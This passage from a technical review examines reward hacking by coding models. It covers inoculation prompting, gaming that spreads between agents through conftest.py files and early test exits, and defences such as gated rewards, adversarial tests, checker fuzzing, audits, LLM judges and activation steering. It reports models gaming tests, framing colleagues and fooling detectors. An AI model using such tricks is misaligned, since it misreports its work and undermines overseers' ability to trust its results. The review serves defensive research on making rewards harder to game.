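Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the instructions. The model learned to game the tests under all six, soonest when asked to and latest when told not to. But on the Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption evaluations, it misbehaved most under the inoculation prompts, which are meant to reduce misconduct. The researchers describe their results as less clear than Anthropic's, and they trained the model only once per version. They also penalized the model for drifting from its original version, a penalty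 that later experiments suggested may reduce misalignment. These results cast doubt on whether inoculation always works, but they are not strong evidence that it increases misconduct.

*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) induced gaming more directly, by fine-tuning models on conversations in which an assistant games its task, often one unrelated to computers. The trained models also gamed unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones, and some misbehaved in other ways. Because the models learned by imitating examples instead of being rewarded for their own attempts, the study shows that gaming can generalise, but not that training on a faulty test suite would cause it to generalise.

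In all three studies, the experimenters supplied the gaming or knowledge of how to do it, and the other misconduct arose unprompted. The studies are therefore better evidence of what gaming can lead to than of how often ordinary training produces it. Misconduct may also spread less when a model discovers the tricks for itself, since a model trained on documents about "reward hacking" might learn from them to associate the tricks with bad behaviour in general.

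### How gaming passes between agents

An agent that has learned to game tests can influence others without any further training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* took two models that had learned tricks through documents and reinforcement learning, and gave their passing programs to other models as references for new tasks. The source based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mainly used `conftest.py` files, and the one based on Gemma-3-12B mainly ended the test run early. With ten references, these were the shares of the other models' submissions that contained a confirmed trick:

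| Model given the references | `conftest.py` source | Early-exit source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.4% | 0.2% |

A `conftest.py` file looks like a normal part of a test setup, which may be why models copied it more readily than a command that ends the program. The weakest models may have been unable to reproduce the trick. GPT-5.5 was certainly capable enough, and its rate was low only until it received error reports and could try again. It then used a trick in 24.9% of the cases where its first submission had failed.

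The sources could also pass on tricks by writing plans instead of code. When Llama-3.3-70B worked from plans that the Qwen source wrote and revised after failures, it used a trick on 40.9% of problems. It never used one when the plans came from a version of Qwen that hadn't learned to game tests.

The experiment depended on the source models' earlier preparation, since those that had only read the documents, or had only undergone reinforcement learning, passed on almost no gaming. The receiving models had no such preparation, but they had examples in their context. They gamed by imitating these examples, which requires no change to the model itself.

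Tricks can spread further when each agent learns from the previous agent's passing programs. Let $k$ be the number of references, $\theta_1$ the chance that an agent copies a trick when exactly one reference contains it, and $u_0$ the agent's success rate when none does. While tricks are rare, each step multiplies their share of the passing programs by about

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

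With five references and a 10% chance of copying, an agent that solves 40% of tasks honestly has $\mathcal{R} = 1.25$, so a 2% share of tricks grows to 2.5% at the next step. If it solves 90% of tasks honestly, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.56 and the share falls to about 1.1%, because honest programs crowd out the tricks. In the experiments, gaming tended to fade across the full set of tasks. On hard tasks it persisted in several chains, and among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents the early-exit trick became more common, as did comments justifying it, which also became more persuasive.

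Gaming can also affect how a team of models divides its work. In the experiments, a coordinating model chose among four coders for each task, using their earlier submissions and their records on the exploitable tests. Several coordinators chose the model trained to game tests more often than they chose the same model without that training, even though the coordinators didn't game any tests themselves.

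## Making test-based rewards harder to game

Developers can respond to a gameable reward by adding a second signal to it, strengthening the tests, or having a judge look for cheating. All three change what a coding model gains by gaming the reward, and some give it something new to game.

### Weighted sums and gates

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and sorts their rewards into three families by source. Tool-grounded rewards come from compilers, test suites, coverage counters and similar tools. Reference-based rewards measure how closely an output resembles an accepted one. Learned evaluators are models that score qualities such as readability. Masud and colleagues advise developers to rely on test results wherever tests exist, because similarity may not reflect what a program does. The leap-year function with 200 in place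 of 400 differs from the correct one by a single character, so a similarity reward would give it a nearly perfect score, higher than that of a correct function written in another way.

Developers who want several qualities at once usually add up the scores with fixed weights. Suppose a coder's reward is 60% the share of tests passed and 40% a style score for comments and layout. A gate changes this by giving no reward at all unless every test passes:

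| Program | Tests passed | Style | Weighted sum | With a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function, no comments | 4 of 4 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| `y%4==0`, well documented | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.85 | 0 |
| `return False`, well documented | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Lookup table, well documented | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the weighted sum, even a well-commented `return False` scores higher than the correct function. Reducing the style weight has limited effect, because with $n$ tests, a perfect style score can make up for one failed test whenever the style weight exceeds $1/(n+1)$. That threshold is 20% for four tests but only about 1% for 100.

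GRPO makes this worse because it rescales the rewards within each group. If all eight attempts in a group fail the same tests but one has good comments, that one gets an advantage of +2.65, even if style counts for only 1% of the reward.

Coverage can compensate for wrong tests in the same way. Suppose half of a test writer's reward is the share of expected results that are right, and the other half is the share of condition outcomes reached. A single correct test for 2024 reaches two of the six outcomes and earns 0.67. A suite that is right about 2024 and 2023 but wrong about 1900 and 2000 earns 0.75, because it reaches all six. A gate that requires every expected result to be right would give the second suite 0.

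For this reason, Masud and colleagues recommend gating or filtering, as in Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only when the resulting code passes its tests. They found that fixed weighted sums are common and conditional rewards are still rare. With a gate, if no attempt passes, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing. A gate also doesn't stop the lookup table, which passes every test. The survey lists reward hacking as a danger of learned evaluators, but coding agents have gamed tests often enough that the warning should cover tool-grounded rewards too.

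### Checking the reward during training

Masud and colleagues also propose a reporting standard. Developers would name the component closest to the real goal, put the components on a common scale, and report how much the results depend on the weights. They would treat correctness as a constraint, so that no other score could compensate for a failed check. The standard then asks for three diagnostics:

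- the rank correlation between the proxy and a more trustworthy measure, where one exists
- a check during training for reward that rises while accuracy doesn't
- an ablation of each component, which means removing it and measuring the effect on the real task instead of on the total reward

The first two diagnostics complement each other. The rank correlation between visible tests passed and years classified correctly is 0.95 across four leap-year programs: the correct function, the version with 200, `y%4==0` and `return False`. Adding the lookup table lowers it to 0.67. A developer who measured the correlation before training, when no attempt was a lookup table, would have found the tests an excellent proxy for correctness.

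An ablation would show, for example, what MIST-RL's bonus for strict assertions contributes, which its developers never measured. The standard is advice that Masud and colleagues drew from a literature review. They ran no experiments, so they don't show that following it reduces gaming.

### Adding tests that wrong programs fail

Held-out tests would expose the lookup table, but only if they are kept out of the reward. If developers keep choosing the model version with the best held-out score, the selection also optimizes for those tests. Locking the visible test files stops the coding model from editing them, but it can still write code that special-cases them. Zhong and colleagues tried locking only on models that had already been trained.

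A better suite needs inputs that make plausible but wrong programs fail. Codeforces, a programming-contest site, lets contestants "hack" one another by submitting an input that breaks a rival's program. *Codehacks* (2025) collects 288,617 successful hacks on 5,578 problems, all exposing errors that the site's standard tests had missed.

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, automated the process. Their system first tests its own validator, which decides whether an input is allowed, and its own checker, which decides whether an output is right. A language model looks for illegal inputs that the validator accepts and legal ones that it rejects, then does the same with outputs for the checker. People had to repair these tools in under 5% of cases.

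The model then studies the target program, runs small experiments on it and writes code that generates an input intended to make it fail. The model never supplies the expected output, which comes from running a trusted solution on the same input. For the leap-year function that checks divisibility by 200 instead of 400, the model would only have to propose 2200, and the trusted solution would return false.

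Shi and colleagues added such hacks to CodeContests+, an existing collection of contest problems and tests. Half of the 2,000 problems they used had an ordinary judge, and half needed a special one, for instance because several answers were acceptable:

| Test suite | Right programs accepted (ordinary judge) | Wrong programs rejected (ordinary judge) | Right programs accepted (special judge) | Wrong programs rejected (special judge) |
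|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 96.02% | 85.72% | 96.62% | 84.04% |
| With hacks added | 95.86% | 96.31% | 96.38% | 96.05% |

The share of incorrect programs accepted fell from about 15% to 4%, while the share of correct programs accepted barely changed. The improvement would probably be smaller on new programs, because the hacks targeted incorrect programs from the same collection.

The method also needs a capable attacker. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the wrong programs it targeted when it could reason first and 23.8% when it couldn't. GPT-5-Mini broke 51.4% and Gemini 3 Flash 35.7%, so even the best of these attackers missed about a third.

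### Fuzzing the checker before training

Good tests don't help if the program that runs them has a bug. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, proposes attacking that program before any training begins. The procedure generates many deliberately bad answers, gives them to both the checker and a stricter version of it, and looks at the answers that only the first accepts. In one experiment, Ray wrote 100 wrong solutions to simple Python tasks, such as reversing a string, and repaired a faulty checker step by step:

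| Checker | Wrong programs accepted, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Runs visible tests, and also accepts the right text printed to the screen | 55 |
| Requires the function to return the right value | 26 |
| Adds hidden tests | 0 |
| Also checks the function's name | 0 |
| Also sets a time limit | 0 |

The last two steps appear useless only because the earlier steps left no wrong programs for them to catch. In a different order, they might have caught some.

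All 100 programs were wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would also have scored perfectly. Ray found a case of this with jsonschema, an open-source tool that checks structured data. It accepted none of 80 bad inputs, but only because it couldn't parse them. A separate set of 20 programs included four correct ones, and the strict checker accepted all four. That is weak evidence that it isn't too strict, since a checker that rejects one correct program in five would accept all four 41% of the time.

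Ray also ran a small learning experiment on checkers for arithmetic answers and for structured commands to software tools. The agent was a table with one adjustable number for each answer template. With the faulty checker for commands, its average reward reached 1.00 while only 18% of its answers were correct. With the strict checker, both figures were 92%, but they had to match because the strict checker also determined which answers counted as correct. The experiment shows that a simple learner can find such bugs, but it didn't train a language model or include coding tasks.

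### Auditing attempts that already passed

Tests written in advance catch only the mistakes that somebody anticipated. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead generates new tests in response to each attempt. An auditing model, GPT-5.5, lists the requirements in the task description and looks for any that the agent's patch may have missed. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that the reference solution must pass and the patch must fail. A second agent then checks that the task requires the behaviour being tested. Running every new test on the reference solution avoids the error that spoiled most of the added tests in the hackability audit.

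The attempts came from recent Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini models:

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted by a new test | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7%, then 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5%, then 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4%, then 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7%, then 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4%, then 16.5% |
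| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6%, then 33.2% |

DeepSWE supplied 80% of the refuted attempts, so the overall figure mostly describes that benchmark. The figures also combine gaming with oversights. One agent gamed tests that required a compressed file to be smaller than another by cutting off the end of the file, which made it unreadable. Another agent overlooked what happens when a program assigns a reversed list to itself.

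Like a mutation reward, the audit needs a correct reference solution, because TestJack discards any test that the reference fails. The audit examines only passing attempts, so it can't find tests that reject correct code, which were OpenAI's main complaint about SWE-bench Verified.

Cost is another obstacle to using such audits as a reward. A full audit cost about $9 per passing attempt on the three benchmarks for which Yao and colleagues compare costs. At that price, auditing 100,000 passing attempts during training would cost about $900,000. They also tried a cheaper version that audits a random sample of attempts and reuses the resulting tests on all other attempts at the same task. It cost 15.4% as much and found 72.4% of the attempts that the full audit had refuted.

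But the full audit confirmed only 49.2% of the cheaper version's refutations. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions, since a shared test can penalise attempts based on a different reading of the task. Used as a reward, the cheaper version might therefore reject a lot of acceptable code. Both percentages use the full audit as the standard, so neither measures how often people would agree with the verdicts.

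### When a trained model writes the tests

A developer could get new tests more cheaply from a trained test writer, such as the one in CURE or UTRL, but that model was also trained with a reward that can be gamed. For this reason, UTRL had to include a minimum number of tests in its reward, and MIST-RL had to cap assertion scores. If a developer uses such a model to repair the coder's reward, that reward will depend on how well the test writer's reward was designed.

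A reference solution can show whether a test's expected result is right, but not whether an important test is missing. Suppose a test writer trained on mutants of a leap-year function, none of which changed 400 to 200, and so never learned to test years such as 2200. A coder that makes this mistake passes every generated test. Running the tests on the reference solution wouldn't reveal the gap, because every test is correct. If the coder and test writer then train against each other, both may keep earning higher rewards without ever exposing the fault.

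Masud and colleagues class the rewards of CURE and UTRL as execution-based, the kind they consider most dependable. The rewards do come from running tests, but running a test doesn't make it trustworthy. A better check is to score the test writer on wrong programs that weren't used in its training, such as programs that human contestants have hacked.

### Comparing attempts in groups

A developer can have a language model read the record of an attempt and decide whether the coder cheated, instead of improving the tests. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a set of 517 coding conversations for testing such judges. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, and three software engineers reviewed them. The coder is honest in 249 of them, and the rest cover 54 categories of cheating, from editing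 tests to stretching a time limit.

The judges did better when they saw several conversations together. GPT-5.2 had the best detection rate, which rose from 45% when it judged each conversation alone to 63% when it compared ten. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged conversations alone, it never accused an honest agent but missed most of the cheating. Its detection rate rose by 34 percentage points when it compared ten. The other models were Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek 3.2.

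Deshpande and colleagues describe the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but they define the detection rate as a macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for identifying cheating and identifying honest behavior. When TRACE's conversations are judged one at a time, a coin toss would score about 50% by that measure and labeling every conversation honest would score about 33%, so the 45% is a poor result.

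They report that the three best models all wrongly flagged the same 3.5% of honest conversations. Each model's false alarm rate must therefore be at least 3.5%.

When gaming is rare, even a detector with a low false alarm rate can flag more honest attempts than gamed ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts are gamed, and a detector catches 60% of those and flags 3.5% of the honest ones. It would flag 30 gamed attempts and about 33 honest ones.

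Comparison also helps least when gaming is common. The judges identified the type of cheating more accurately when 90% of a group was honest than when 25% was. If all eight of a coder's attempts use the same trick, there is no honest attempt to compare them with. Deshpande and colleagues modelled their groups on GRPO's, but GRPO compares attempts at one task, while TRACE's conversations were written as separate scenarios. Comparing attempts at the same task might be easier, but TRACE can't be used to test this.

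### Reading and steering a model's internal state

A judge that reads an agent's words can be misled by them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* instead uses the model's activations, the long list of numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. The researchers took records of Qwen3.5-27B working on ImpossibleBench and had another model label the sentences in which it hacked or declined to hack. The hacking labels had an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels. The researchers then compared the average activations for the two kinds of sentence to find a direction $u$ that points towards hacking.

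They then limited how far the model's activations could move in that direction. If $h$ is the activation vector for a token, $p$ its position along $u$, and $\tau$ the limit, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\; p - \tau)\,u.$$

With a limit of −8, a token at −3 moves back by 5, while a token at −10 stays where it is. Because many tokens are left alone, this should disturb the model's other abilities less than shifting every token. The researchers also trained a vector to make honest sentences more likely and added it to every token. Each setting had 60 attempts at impossible tasks and 60 at the solvable originals:

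| Setting | Gamed the impossible tests | Submitted honestly | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Limit of −8 along $u$ | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Limit of −12 along $u$ | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Trained vector, strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Rules against gaming in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

These reductions are large, but 60 attempts are too few to distinguish 0% from 3%, and the 82% represents only four more solved tasks than the baseline. Other settings did harm. For example, a limit of −8 along a trained direction reduced the share of solved tasks to 63%.

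Written rules worked about as well as steering. The paper argues that the rules are fragile, and shows that most of their benefit disappeared when the user's message said that passing the tests was the only goal. But the steered models didn't receive that message, so the claim that steering is more robust remains untested. Steering also reduced gaming on tasks outside programming. In the strongest setting, gaming fell from 42% to 6%, but the share of broken answers rose from 4% to 11%.

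### Why a detector becomes another proxy

The researchers did all of this steering after training. They never used their detector as a reward, and they warn against doing so because capable models can learn to disguise their activations. The same risk applies to any detector used in the reward, whether it analyzes activations, code or conversations.

Suppose that, of eight attempts, one uses a trick the detector recognises, one uses a trick it misses, and six fail without gaming the tests. Without the detector, both gamed attempts pass and each gets an advantage of +1.73. If flagged attempts earn a reward of 0, the advantage of the recognised trick drops to −0.38, but that of the missed trick rises to +2.65, so training reinforces the missed trick more strongly than before.

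*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes such a failure in mathematics. The researchers used a small answer-checking model as the reward because it had performed well on fixed data. At each checkpoint, they had GPT-4o score answers to a sample of 1,000 questions. After about 450 iterations, the two scores diverged. The trained model had learned to fool the checker with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long meaningless text, and its accuracy eventually collapsed.

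The researchers could see this only because GPT-4o's scores weren't part of the reward. A developer who penalises flagged code can do the same by keeping a second detector, or a sample for people to read, outside training. The Qwen Team, by contrast, measured the effect of its penalty with the same kind of monitor it used to apply the penalty.

### Which repairs have been tested in training

| Repair | Most realistic test so far |
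|---|---|
| Gate on test results | Training, as in Posterior-GRPO |
| Locked test files | Finished models |
| Adversarial tests | Training of a 4B model |
| Fuzzing the checker | Answer templates and a small table, no language model |
| Auditing passing attempts | Recorded attempts |
| Comparing attempts in groups | Invented conversations |
| Steering activations | One finished model |
| Penalty from a monitor | Training of Qwen-Turbo |

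Researchers have also tried inoculation prompting in training, with conflicting results.

Shi and colleagues' training results seem to conflict with Zhang's, which showed no clear benefit from stricter tests but couldn't rule out a small one. Shi and colleagues added their adversarial tests to CodeContests+ problems and trained Qwen3-4B on them. On 287 problems from another contest site, the resulting model solved more within five attempts than the same model trained on standard tests, at every difficulty level. The contest problems were harder than Zhang's and the model was larger, either of which could explain the difference.

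Shi and colleagues measured how many problems the model solved, so their result doesn't show whether it gamed its tests less. It may instead have learned to handle unusual inputs. To find out, they would need to examine the programs that earned a reward under each suite, as Zhang did.
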